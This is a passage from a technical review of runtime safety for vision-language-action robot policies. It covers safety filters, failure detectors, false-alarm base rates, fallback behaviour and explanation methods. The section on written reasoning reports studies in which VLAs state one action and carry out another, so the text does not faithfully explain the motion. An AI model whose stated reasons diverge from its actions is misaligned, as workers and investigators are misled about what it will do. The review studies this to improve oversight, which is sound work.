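The filters are more useful between the VLA and a conventional scanner chain. There, they could keep the arm away from cartons and the area where the worker usually reaches, so the scanner would stop it less often. The safety controller must be able to override the filters' output, because a detour around a carton can take the arm towards a person. One of Parma and colleagues' controllers did this in simulation.

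### A hazard that the cell's geometry fixes

Perception is less of a problem when the hazard is part of the work cell. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that carries conductive objects near a charged battery. An object can cause a short circuit if it bridges both terminals, but not if it touches only one. The paper counts a hazard when the object comes within 20 mm of both terminals.

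A filter could prevent the object from approaching both terminals at once, or keep it away from each terminal separately. The two rules performed almost equally well once the researchers had chosen a suitable margin for each, even though the first matches the hazard better and seems less restrictive. This is because an object on its way to both terminals has to approach one of them first.

The arm's response when the filter rejected a command mattered much more. The researchers compared four responses in simulation, running an OpenVLA policy for 192 episodes with each. The table shows the results for the rule about both terminals.

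| Response to a rejected command | Tasks completed | Episodes with a hazard | Commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Make a small correction with a CBF | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Search for a permitted command close to the original | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding the arm still was safe but reduced the number of completed tasks by two thirds. The filter also rejected ten times as many commands as it did when the arm retreated, possibly because an arm that stays still keeps receiving the same unsafe command. The two methods that changed the command as little as possible kept the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where it often became a hazard. The smallest correction, which most VLA filters aim for, is therefore not always the safest.

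These figures assume exact geometry. When the filter kept the object away from each terminal and responded by retreating, a typical error of 20 mm in the terminals' positions raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%. A typical error of 10 mm in the clearance allowed for the carried object's size raised it to 12.0%. An engineer can bolt the battery holder down and measure the terminals once, but the size and angle of the carried object depend on what the VLA has picked up and how. Restricting the robot to a fixed list of objects would help, because the filter could then always assume the largest one at its worst angle.

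Cao and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation and don't claim certification. Their results suggest that changing the work cell may work better than filtering. With the terminals 45 mm above the bench, the unfiltered arm carried its load over them and never came within 20 mm of both. The hazard appeared when the researchers raised the terminals into the arm's path. A lower battery holder would help, unless a retrained VLA also carried its load lower. An insulating cap on one terminal would prevent the short circuit whatever path the arm takes.

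## Detecting that the model is failing or has been given an unsafe task

The filter in the battery example can keep a metal part away from the terminals, but it doesn't detect that the part is slipping out of the gripper or that the VLA has spent half a minute reaching for the wrong object. A failure detector looks for such problems by computing a score at each step from the policy's inputs, internal activity or commands, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In most papers, a run counts as failed if the robot doesn't complete its task in time. A box left on the table then counts the same as a box dropped on someone's foot, so a detector that performs well by this measure isn't necessarily good at detecting danger.

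### Unlikely inputs

A policy is more likely to go wrong when its camera images are unlike its training data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns what is normal from successful runs alone, so nobody has to stage failures. A feature extractor turns the images into a list of numbers, and the program appends the joint readings. A flow-matching network then learns to turn these observations into random noise $Z$, the reverse of how a VLA turns noise into motion. An unfamiliar observation usually produces a $Z$ that is larger than typical noise, so the score is the squared length $\lVert Z \rVert^2$.

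The threshold varies during the task and comes from conformal prediction, the method also used to calibrate the spheres around a worker's joints. If new successful runs resemble the calibration runs, at most a chosen share of them will trigger a false alarm. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Random guessing would score about 50%. Using the best of several scoring methods for each task, they averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Choosing the best method separately for each task inflates these averages somewhat.

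An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. When Xu and colleagues gave a real robot a crumpled towel or a towel in a new colour, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes caused false alarms in nearly all the successful runs. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in a simulated task of closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors based on similarity to familiar observations flagged every run, although the policy succeeded in 41% of them.

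### Disagreement between action samples

Sentinel, a system by Agia and colleagues, compares successive action chunks. If a policy outputs 50 actions and the arm carries out 10 before the policy computes a new chunk, the last 40 actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 40 of the new one. These overlapping actions should roughly agree when the run is going well.

Two single chunks can differ just because the policy samples them at random. Sentinel therefore draws many chunks each time and measures the statistical distance $D$ between the two sets over the shared moments. It adds up these distances as the run goes on:

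$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D(\text{old plan}_i, \text{new plan}_i),$$

where $j$ is the number of times the policy has replanned so far. The alarm threshold is a total that 95% of successful calibration runs stay below.

A robot that smoothly puts a box in the wrong place shows no disagreement, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing. Agia and colleagues tested both parts on a real robot pushing a chair, in ten failed and ten successful runs. The disagreement score caught eight failures and raised one false alarm. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, caught nine and raised no false alarms. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. With so few runs, the combined system's true detection rate could be as low as 74% and its false-alarm rate as high as 39%, each at 95% confidence.

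Drawing many samples is slow. Xu and colleagues needed 1.45 seconds per step to reproduce the disagreement score with 256 samples, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the single chunks that the VLA has already produced. It divides the mismatch by the speed of the planned motion, because a small disagreement matters more in slow, precise work. A second score measures how unusual the activity in the VLA's last layer is compared with its activity on the training data. The two scores add about 1 millisecond in total to a 77-millisecond π0.5 cycle.

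The disagreement score needs heavy smoothing, with each new value given a weight of only one tenth. After a sudden change, the smoothed score takes seven chunks to move more than halfway to its new level, or 3.5 seconds if the arm follows each chunk for half a second. The last-layer score needs no smoothing and tends to react earlier, but it is less accurate. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a VLA that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and that robots around people can't rely on it alone. *ActProbe* (2026) also reads only the chunks the policy sends out, but scores them with a trained network, and reports alarms that come before the failure is visible.

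### Failure scores from the model's internal activity

*SAFE* (2025) is based on the observation that a VLA's internal activity looks similar in failed runs across different tasks. It trains a small network to score runs from the activity in the VLA's last layer, with high scores for failed runs and low scores for successful ones. The training labels record only whether each run succeeded or failed. In simulated tasks absent from training, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond.

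SAFE needs examples of failure. Its real-robot experiment used 30 failed and 30 successful runs for each of 13 tasks. Collecting that many failures is practical for missed grasps, but nobody can do the same for injuries such as a crushed hand.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, avoid this by training on successes only. They fit a linear function that reads from the VLA's activity how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The score compares this reading $\hat\zeta_t$ with what the clock would suggest:

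$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If that is 20 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 15. A reading of 0.7 at that point gives a score of 0.45, which suggests that the robot is stuck. A failed run outscored a successful one about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on real robots.

Neither score shows what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) builds its alarm from internal features with readable names, such as one for the gripper closing early, so an engineer can see which ones led to the alarm.

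### Whether the alarm comes in time

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with eight earlier ones on four simulated policies. The ReAP detector scores the current image and predicts how the scene's features will change if the arm carries out the planned chunk. The table shows the range across policies for ReAP and four of the earlier detectors. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines a measure of how unlikely the inputs are with the spread of sampled actions. The last column gives the average share of a failed run that had passed before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as 100%.

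| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's disagreement score (three policies) | 51–58% | 24–35% |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 53–86% | 45–81% |
| FIPER | 60–87% | 49–81% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 56–87% | 38–72% |
| ReAP | 77–87% | 31–59% |

Sentinel's score raised the earliest alarms here, but it raised them in successful and failed runs alike, with an accuracy close to 50%. ReAP was the most consistent, and its balanced accuracy averaged 80% on three real tasks.

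The arm in the earlier examples, moving at 1.0 m/s, needs 0.55 seconds to react and brake, so an alarm has to come at least 0.55 seconds before the harm. Detection time given as a percentage of the run doesn't show whether an alarm meets that requirement. In a 20-second run, an alarm at 40% comes at 8 seconds. If the part slips at 12 seconds, the alarm is 4 seconds early, but if it slips at 5 seconds, the alarm is 3 seconds late. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, about 25 times as long as the arm takes to stop.

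*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) checks for failure just before the gripper closes. The program predicts what the cameras will show just after closing and aborts if the grasp looks likely to fail. In 50 live attempts with a cup, it stopped 22 of 25 failing grasps and wrongly stopped 2 of 25 good ones. In another 50 with a box, it stopped all 22 failing grasps but also 7 of 28 good ones. By design, any abort comes before the grasp, but the method covers only failures that follow from the grasp.

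#### A clock as a failure detector

Many published results may owe more to elapsed time than to the robot's behaviour. In most tests a successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues to the time limit. An alarm that simply goes off after a fixed time will then mostly go off in failed runs. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, work out how well such a clock can do. If $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by time $\tau$, its best balanced accuracy is

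$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_\tau\,[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)]\right).$$

If 95% of successes end within 30 seconds and every failure lasts 60, the clock reaches 97.5% without any sensor.

Li and colleagues reran FIPER on its five original tasks. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of them, scoring 97% to FIPER's 71% on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. FIPER did better on measures that reward early alarms, where the clock never had a significant lead. But among runs still going after a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER's balanced accuracy was only 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough data. In a separate experiment with a GR00T policy, changing only the rule for when runs end raised the clock's score from 50% to 96.5%.

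A timer is a good way to detect a stuck robot and needs much less computation than a neural network, but it won't stop an arm in time to prevent a drop. Comparing a detector with a timer is particularly important when the detector's score tends to rise with time. Sentinel's total grows with each new chunk, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' score would rise steadily even if their probe always gave the same reading. Before adopting either, an integrator should measure how much it improves on a timer for runs of equal length.

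### One real alarm in 22

Suppose a VLA fails in one task out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the successful runs. That detector is better than most results above. In 100,000 tasks, it catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only about 1 in 22 alarms is real.

A line that completes one task a minute for 16 hours a day would have about 20 alarms a day, of which about one would be real. If an operator takes two minutes to check each alarm, the line loses 40 minutes a day. After a few weeks, the operator may start resetting alarms without checking them.

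Research papers seldom show this problem because the policies they test fail often. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, π0 failed in about a fifth of its runs. At that failure rate, 92% of the example detector's alarms would be real. In Zheng and colleagues' cup test, where half the grasps failed, 22 of 24 aborts were justified. If one grasp in 1,000 failed, about one in 92 of the same program's aborts would be justified. Improving the VLA therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, even if the detector works as well as before.

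The false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. A conformal threshold calibrated on $n$ successful runs can't guarantee a rate below $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing that rate would take about 1,050 runs. Agia and colleagues used 50 in simulation and 10 on the real robot, enough to guarantee false-alarm rates of about 2% and 9%.

Requiring two detectors to agree would also reduce false alarms. If each had the example's error rates and their errors were independent, the pair would catch 90% of failures, and about 7 in 10 alarms would be real. Two detectors that use the same camera are unlikely to be independent, though. Sentinel, VLA-FAIL and ReAP instead raise an alarm when either of their two scores is high, which catches more failures but adds false alarms.

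It may be easier to make each false alarm less disruptive. If the arm slows down for two seconds while the VLA computes a new action chunk, 20 false alarms a day would slow it for a total of 40 seconds. The operator would then have to come only if the score stays high.

### Hazards of meaning

A VLA can hand someone a knife blade-first without triggering any of these detectors. The images may be familiar, successive action chunks may agree, and the run succeeds. The laser scanner can't detect the problem either. Pouring hot tea next to someone's hand can likewise be smooth, slow and successful.

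An engineer can turn some of these hazards into rules. For the knife, let $b$ be the direction from handle to tip and $r$ the direction from the knife to the person's hand, both as unit vectors. The rule

$$b \cdot r \le 0$$

makes the tip point sideways or away from the hand. For the tea, a rule might forbid tilting the cup by more than 10 degrees while a hand is within 50 cm. A computer can check such rules in every control cycle, and the engineer can test them on every object on the permitted list. However, something still has to recognise the knife, find its tip and locate the hand. If the recognition model labels the knife as a spatula, the rule never applies. Temperature is harder still, because an ordinary camera can't measure it. The engineer can have the program treat every unidentified object as sharp and every liquid as hot, but the robot will then refuse many harmless requests.

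A vision-language model can instead judge the instruction, the plan and the scene together. This could catch combinations nobody wrote a rule for, such as putting a bottle of solvent beside a heater, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Agia and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the model's input, although they tested it on judging progress, not danger. GPT-4o flagged every run of the box-closing task as a failure when it was given a single image. When it was given video, it caught 77% of failures and accepted 91% of successes. Newer models should do better, but an integrator needs to test any such check on harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, because a check that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of hazards.

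The program usually has time to check an instruction before the arm moves. But a reasonable instruction such as "hand me the knife" can still be dangerous, depending on how the VLA grasps the knife. The program therefore needs another check after the grasp, while the arm can still wait with the blade away from the person. The VLA may also fail to follow an approved instruction. The same checks can screen out instructions meant to cause harm.

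If knives are acceptable only because of one of these checks, that check would become a safety function. Using a blunt tool, or a holder that exposes only the handle, avoids relying on the check.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

Stopping at once is often the obvious response, but Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that an action interrupted halfway can create risks of its own. The engineer has to decide in advance how the robot should leave each stage of a task. Some possible exits are:

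| When the alarm comes | Risk of stopping at once | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is holding a heavy part above the bench | The part slips and falls | Lower the part onto the bench, then stop |
| The arm is pouring hot liquid | The liquid keeps flowing | Turn the container upright, then stop |
| A person has taken hold of a knife's handle | The person pulls against the gripper | Hold still and release slowly |
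| A humanoid is carrying a box | The robot falls over | Keep balancing, put the box down, then sit or kneel |

These exits take time, so they suit an alarm about the policy better than an alarm about a person's position. If someone walks into the scanner's field, a bolted-down arm should still brake immediately. The scanner must also be able to stop the arm during an exit, because lowering a part is dangerous if a hand is underneath. A conventional program has to generate the exit, using measurements that don't depend on the VLA, because the alarm is a reason to distrust the VLA's next command.

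Gill-Lakhowal notes that a factory's existing machine states and safety functions may already define exits, but that engineers should verify what they cover. Gill-Lakhowal recommends choosing random points at which to withdraw the robot's permission to act, and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Testing every half second of a 20-second task, for each of six kinds of part, would take 240 trials. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

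The detector papers provide little evidence about what happens after an alarm. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on the real robot but didn't let them change its motion, and Zheng and colleagues didn't evaluate what happened after an abort. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit of intervening has not yet been shown.

### Modular guardrails and silent failures

Or argues that failure detectors, safety filters and checks of meaning each cover only part of the problem. In the review, a silent failure occurs when a robot's software authorises an action that is unacceptable in the real situation or that the available evidence doesn't justify. The software keeps running, so nothing alerts the operator. One example is Or's warehouse robot with the outdated map. The instruction "move to the target pallet" passes a check of meaning because it is harmless, but nothing checks the map.

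Or therefore proposes an authorisation step between the model and the motors. Separate modules cover the meaning of the request, the reliability of the robot's perception of its surroundings, physical feasibility, site rules, timing, the fallback and the record of the decision. The robot carries out the action only if every module approves. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter would fail the fallback check because it sends the VLA's own command when it can't find a safe one.

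Modules are practical because an engineer can test a blade rule separately, keep it when someone retrains the VLA, and see from the log which check blocked an action. This would be much harder if the VLA had learned all its safe behaviour during training.

But requiring every module to approve an action increases false alarms. If seven modules each wrongly reject 2% of good actions, and do so independently, together they reject 13%. Modules that share a camera can also approve the same bad action for the same reason. And some hazards can go unchecked. One module might approve handing over a knife and another might approve the arm's speed and distance, while neither checks where the blade points. Dividing the work into modules doesn't ensure that the list of checks is complete, which is the hard part of a risk assessment.

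The definition of a silent failure is also hard to apply in operation. It depends on the true state of the world, which the robot can't observe directly, and it includes actions that turned out well but lacked enough evidence. Or's review proposes ways to evaluate guardrails but doesn't test the combined design. An integrator could start in a test cell with an independent motion-capture system, replay the logs and count how often the modules approved an action that the more accurate measurements would have ruled out.

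## Explaining a robot's action from its inputs, its concepts and its stated reasons

Stopping the arm can prevent an injury, but it doesn't explain why the arm was moving the wrong way. Suppose the VLA at the packing bench is told to "put the metal part in the box", but the arm heads for a worker's grey glove, 20 cm to the left of the part. The scanner chain stops the arm, and several people want to know what happened.

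The worker mainly needs to predict the robot's next move, preferably before it starts. Khan and colleagues use the term "cognitive safety" for a worker's ability to understand, anticipate and trust a robot. The engineer is looking for a fault, such as a VLA that confuses grey gloves with metal. An assessor wants to know whether the same error could occur in untested situations. If the scanner chain had failed, an accident investigator would have to reconstruct that one motion.

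An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the action, which a plausible explanation may fail to do. The arm may have moved towards the glove because the VLA mistook it for the part, or because the part always lay in that spot on the bench during training. An engineer can test both explanations by changing the supposed cause. If the glove's colour caused the error, the arm should go to the part when the worker wears orange gloves. If the spot caused it, the arm should go there even when no hand is on the bench.

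### Which parts of the image mattered

A saliency map colours each part of an image according to its influence on the model's output. The simplest kind shows attention weights, which Park and colleagues used in their safety filter. But a large weight on part of an image doesn't show how that part affected the action. *STAR* (2026), which describes a way to adjust a VLA's internal activity while it runs, reports that actions can come to depend more on the task object without any visible shift in attention.

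Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, combine attention with gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an internal value changes slightly. For each attention head, they multiply the attention weights $A$ by the corresponding gradients $G$, entry by entry, and keep only the positive results:

$$\Gamma = \max(0,\; G \odot A).$$

An image patch therefore scores highly only if the attention head weighted it and more weight would have strengthened the output. A flow-matching VLA processes the image features again at every denoising step, so the program averages the scores over the steps and also combines them across heads and layers. This produces a 16 × 16 map for each camera, a score for each word of the instruction and a score for each reading of the robot's own state.

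To test the maps, Agrawal and colleagues masked the highlighted patches and checked whether the robot's actions and task success changed more than when they masked equally many random patches. They also ran the reverse test, giving the model only the highlighted patches. The model was Evo-1, a small VLA, and all the tasks were simulated. The maps did better than random patches on both sets of tasks. Compared with a simpler method that averages attention, they were better on one set until the effect levelled off, but on the other only when more than half of the patches remained visible.

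The comparison with random patches is necessary because a masked image is unlike the training data and can disrupt the VLA whatever the mask covers. It is also a fairly low bar, since a map that highlighted every object on the bench might pass. The engineer needs to know why the arm chose the glove over the part. Agrawal and colleagues compute their gradients from the sum of the squared outputs, which mostly reflects what strengthened the motion in the direction it already had. To compare the two objects, the engineer could use

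$$\phi = u \cdot a$$

instead, where $a$ is the planned movement and $u$ is a unit vector pointing from the part to the glove. The map would then highlight whatever drew the arm to the glove and away from the part.

*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) avoids gradients by blurring random cells of a 7 × 7 grid over the image 100 times and recording how much π0.5's action changes. The engineer should use the same starting noise each time, or some of the change will come from random sampling. If the image shows a 70 cm width of bench, each cell covers 10 cm, which is fine enough to separate the glove from the part but not the glove's fingertips from its palm.

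In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked a whole source of information by preventing the action-generating stage of two VLAs from attending to either the instruction or the images. The table shows the share of LIBERO-Goal tasks completed.

| Blocked during action generation | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| Instruction | 96.5% | 0% |
| Images | 4.0% | 16.0% |

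π0.5 does use its instruction: its success rate fell to 11.5% when Shi and colleagues blocked the earlier exchange between image and instruction. The instruction had already influenced the model's representation of the image before action generation began, so an engineer who looked only at the last stage could miss a misread instruction. Shi and colleagues also found that both models concentrated on relevant regions but often ignored small changes in wording. A map centred on the right object therefore doesn't show that the VLA followed the instruction.

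An accident investigator can run tests like these only if the cell stored the camera images, joint readings, instruction, model version and starting noise. Without the noise, the investigator can't reproduce the action chunk and can only estimate how often the VLA would have produced a similar one.

### Deciding through named concepts

Even a faithful map does not show whether the glove's colour, shape or position mattered. An alternative is a model that makes its decisions using named concepts, such as "blade" or "handle". In the strictest version, the last stage receives only the concept scores. An engineer can then switch off one concept and see whether the decision changes.

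In *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria*, Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues (2025) used a looser version on a UR5e arm that hands tools to a worker. The YOLOv5 detector finds the tools in a camera image. The program crops each tool, adds depth data and passes the result to a grasping network, which estimates the quality of a grasp at every pixel, its angle and how wide the gripper should open. An added concept layer extracts features that the researchers had correlated with tool types. The presence or absence of a concept rules out some grasps and adjusts others, so that the robot holds the tool safely for the handover.

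The researchers trained the detector on their own images of eight types of tool, taken from above and the side. For grasping, they used Jacquard, a dataset of everyday objects with grasps tested in simulation. The detector reached a mean average precision of 0.96, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. The robot picked up its target in 81.4% of 70 attempts, not counting failures caused by the detector. Neither figure measures whether the concepts made a handover safer.

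The concept layer also responded similarly to knives, files and screwdrivers. This wouldn't matter for a rule that treats all three as sharp, but a rule that applies only to knives would need a better way to recognise them.

Farhad and colleagues point out that engineers can add the concept layer to a finished network while freezing its original weights, apparently without affecting performance. The concepts would then explain why the program rejected or rotated a grasp, but not why the network proposed it.

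In the glove example, this system has no concept that would capture the problem, because none of its eight classes is a hand. When the detector mistook one tool for another, the program still generated a grasp, so it would probably do the same for a glove that the detector had labelled "pliers".

### Tracing the motion to training demonstrations

The cause may also lie in the VLA's training data. Suppose that in 40 of 5,000 demonstrations, someone in grey gloves held out the part and the arm took it from their hand. The VLA may have learned to associate grey gloves with parts to pick up.

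An influence function estimates how a model would have behaved without a particular demonstration, so that nobody has to retrain it 5,000 times. Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $L(z,\theta)$ the training error on demonstration $z$, and $f$ the distance the arm moves towards the glove. Leaving out $z$ changes $f$ by roughly

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta),$$

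where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training error. A large negative value means that the arm would have moved less towards the glove without that demonstration. The engineer can rank the demonstrations by this value and watch the recordings at the top of the list.

CUPID (Agia et al., 2025) applies influence functions to robot policies. It estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's performance over whole runs, to help select better training data. Explaining one dangerous motion is a different use, and a ranking by overall performance might not single out the 40 glove demonstrations if they helped with most tasks.

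The estimate is rough for a large VLA because a program has to approximate $H$, which has 9 billion billion entries for a model with 3 billion parameters. The formula also estimates the effect of removing only one demonstration at a time. If 39 similar ones remain, removing the fortieth may change almost nothing, even though the group as a whole caused the error. The decisive test is to retrain without all 40 and see whether the arm still reaches for the glove. Even this test won't reveal a cause in the pretraining images and text, which the factory probably doesn't have.

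### Reasons the robot writes down

Some VLAs generate a short text before each action chunk, such as "The part is on the right. Move to the part and grasp it." Of the four methods, only this one produces output a worker could read while the robot is running. Because the text comes first, it looks like the reason for the action.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Under their strictest definition, the camera image may influence the action only through the written steps, so if someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in those steps, the car must turn right. They also show that checking the text for consistency isn't enough, because a policy could produce a consistent account and compute its action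 some other way.

The strict definition seems too demanding for a robot arm. "Move to the part" doesn't give the part's position to the nearest millimetre, so the arm still needs the image. A more reasonable requirement is that the text determines which object the arm approaches and what it does there, while the image supplies the details.

Written reasoning can improve a robot's performance without faithfully explaining its actions, because it can help during training. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained policies on written reasoning but left it out of some examples. In simulation, these policies completed about 90% of tasks without writing out any reasoning, roughly as many as policies that wrote it out each time. On real robots, writing out the reasoning still worked best. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable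 Robot Manipulation* (2026) also argues that reasoning helps when it shapes the model's internal representations.

#### Changing the text and watching the arm

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a VLA for robot arms, and ran the same 100 simulated episodes with each version.

| Text given to the VLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
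| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Intended actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences from the VLA's own reasoning was statistically significant, although effects of up to about 10 percentage points could have gone undetected. The edits changed the arm's behaviour, including the gripper command in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, but the changes didn't follow the meaning of the text.

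In a larger test, the VLA's texts included an intention to grasp or release in 81% of cases. The gripper then moved as stated in 9.0% of those cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the rest, it moved by 2 mm at most. Many of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, because a closed gripper can't close further and an arm still moving towards a part doesn't need to grip yet, but the opposite movements are less likely to be harmless.

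In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result with the same model. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 simulated episodes for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct instruction's own reasoning | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
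| Names the wrong object | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Taken from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last row, only the reasoning named the right object, and it raised success by 48 percentage points, so the text can cause the action. The two results are compatible if DeepThinkVLA relies on its text mainly when the image and instruction leave the goal unclear. Karnik and colleagues kept the instruction correct, whereas Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks that share one scene, so the image alone can't show which task to do. On three other groups of tasks, where the image reveals more about the task, swapping names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

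At the packing bench, the instruction names the part and the part is in plain view. The VLA's written reasoning seems to affect its actions least in situations like this, so the VLA could output "move to the part" while the arm reaches for the glove.

#### Accurate text and influential text

In driving models, a text can describe an action correctly without causing it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four such models and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any new wording can shift the path slightly.

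When AutoVLA's stated decision was to go left or right, its path went that way in 187 of 202 scenes. But changing the stated decision moved the path by an average of 1 to 20 cm, compared with 45 cm for deleting the text and 2.4 m for blanking the cameras. Changing Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision moved its path farther, by 48 to 64 cm, but the path matched the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes. Some of those mismatches may be slight shifts to one side on a road that bends the other way.

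A passenger could use AutoVLA's text to predict the vehicle's next turn, but an accident investigator shouldn't assume the text caused the turn.

How much a model's stated reasons influence its actions also depends on the kind of decision. Karnik and colleagues used a second model to steer Alpamayo-1.5 towards correct reasoning, and collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult simulated drives, partly because the car braked more after the model wrote that it should. In the one scene that *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested, giving the same model contradictory reasons did not change its path. An integrator therefore has to test the specific VLA on the decisions that matter in the cell.

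Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the camera images. When they erased an object that a model had given as its reason, the model's new text no longer mentioned it, but the new path sometimes contradicted that text. The engineer at the packing bench could do the same by replacing the glove with realistic empty bench, which disturbs the image less than a grey mask does.

*Do What You Say* (2025) tries to make a robot's actions match its written plan during operation. According to Karnik and colleagues, the method compares several candidate actions with the plan and selects those that follow it. This should make the plan a better guide to the robot's next movement, but the plan can still be wrong.

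### How people respond to explanations

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a robot arm. The robot placed four pieces of each puzzle and the person placed three. In three of the puzzles, the robot was made to freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or fail to grip one. It then either carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong, or explained the error. Some participants experienced the same failure three times, and others experienced three different ones.

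Participants rated the robot as more trustworthy and intelligent when it acknowledged its failure, especially after a bad grip or a misplaced piece. Repeating the same failure did less damage than varying it. However, the robot also apologised whenever it acknowledged a failure, and it corrected the mistake when it explained a bad grip or misplaced piece, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the explanation. The researchers also wrote the explanations in advance, so these were always true, and none of the failures could hurt anyone.

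Trust ratings don't show whether people can predict what the robot will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent's movements, guessed its next action, read an explanation and guessed again. They guessed significantly more accurately with the new method's explanations than with none, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that with explanations written by people. Predicting the next action is closer to what a worker beside a robot needs to do, although these participants only watched the agent and weren't working within its reach.

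Other studies disagree about whether explanations increase trust. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 22 of 30 people preferred a mobile robot that explained itself, and participants reported higher trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations had no significant effect on trust and suggests that people care more about whether the plan is correct. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* reports that explanations affected trust and acceptance but not anxiety, so explanations may do little to reduce the stress of working beside an unpredictable arm.

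People can trust a robot too much. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants tended to follow a healthcare robot's recommendation when it contradicted a person's memory, and usually assumed that the person had forgotten something. They relied on the robot too much whether it gave little or a lot of information about itself. At the packing bench, a screen that says "picking up the metal part" would be less safe than a blank one if a worker trusted the message and left a hand where it was while the arm moved towards it.

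Defenders of explanations can reply that this danger can be measured. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks people to guess what a language model will answer, not what the right answer is, before and after they read its explanation. An integrator could stop a video just before the arm moves, ask workers to point to where it will go, show them the VLA's text and ask again. The test has to include motions that contradict the text. If workers change a correct guess to a wrong one, the explanation is doing harm. The integrator would need quite a few participants, because even if none of 60 were misled, the true share of workers who would be misled could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

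A conventional program can produce the worker's display without using the VLA's text. It can calculate the arm's path from the action chunk, after any safety filter has corrected the chunk, and project the path onto the bench. A worker who sees the projected path end at the glove can pull back without knowing why the arm is going there. If a chunk lasts 2.5 seconds but the VLA replaces it after half a second, only the first half-second of the path is settled, so the projection should mark the rest as provisional.

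## Reading and steering the model's internal features

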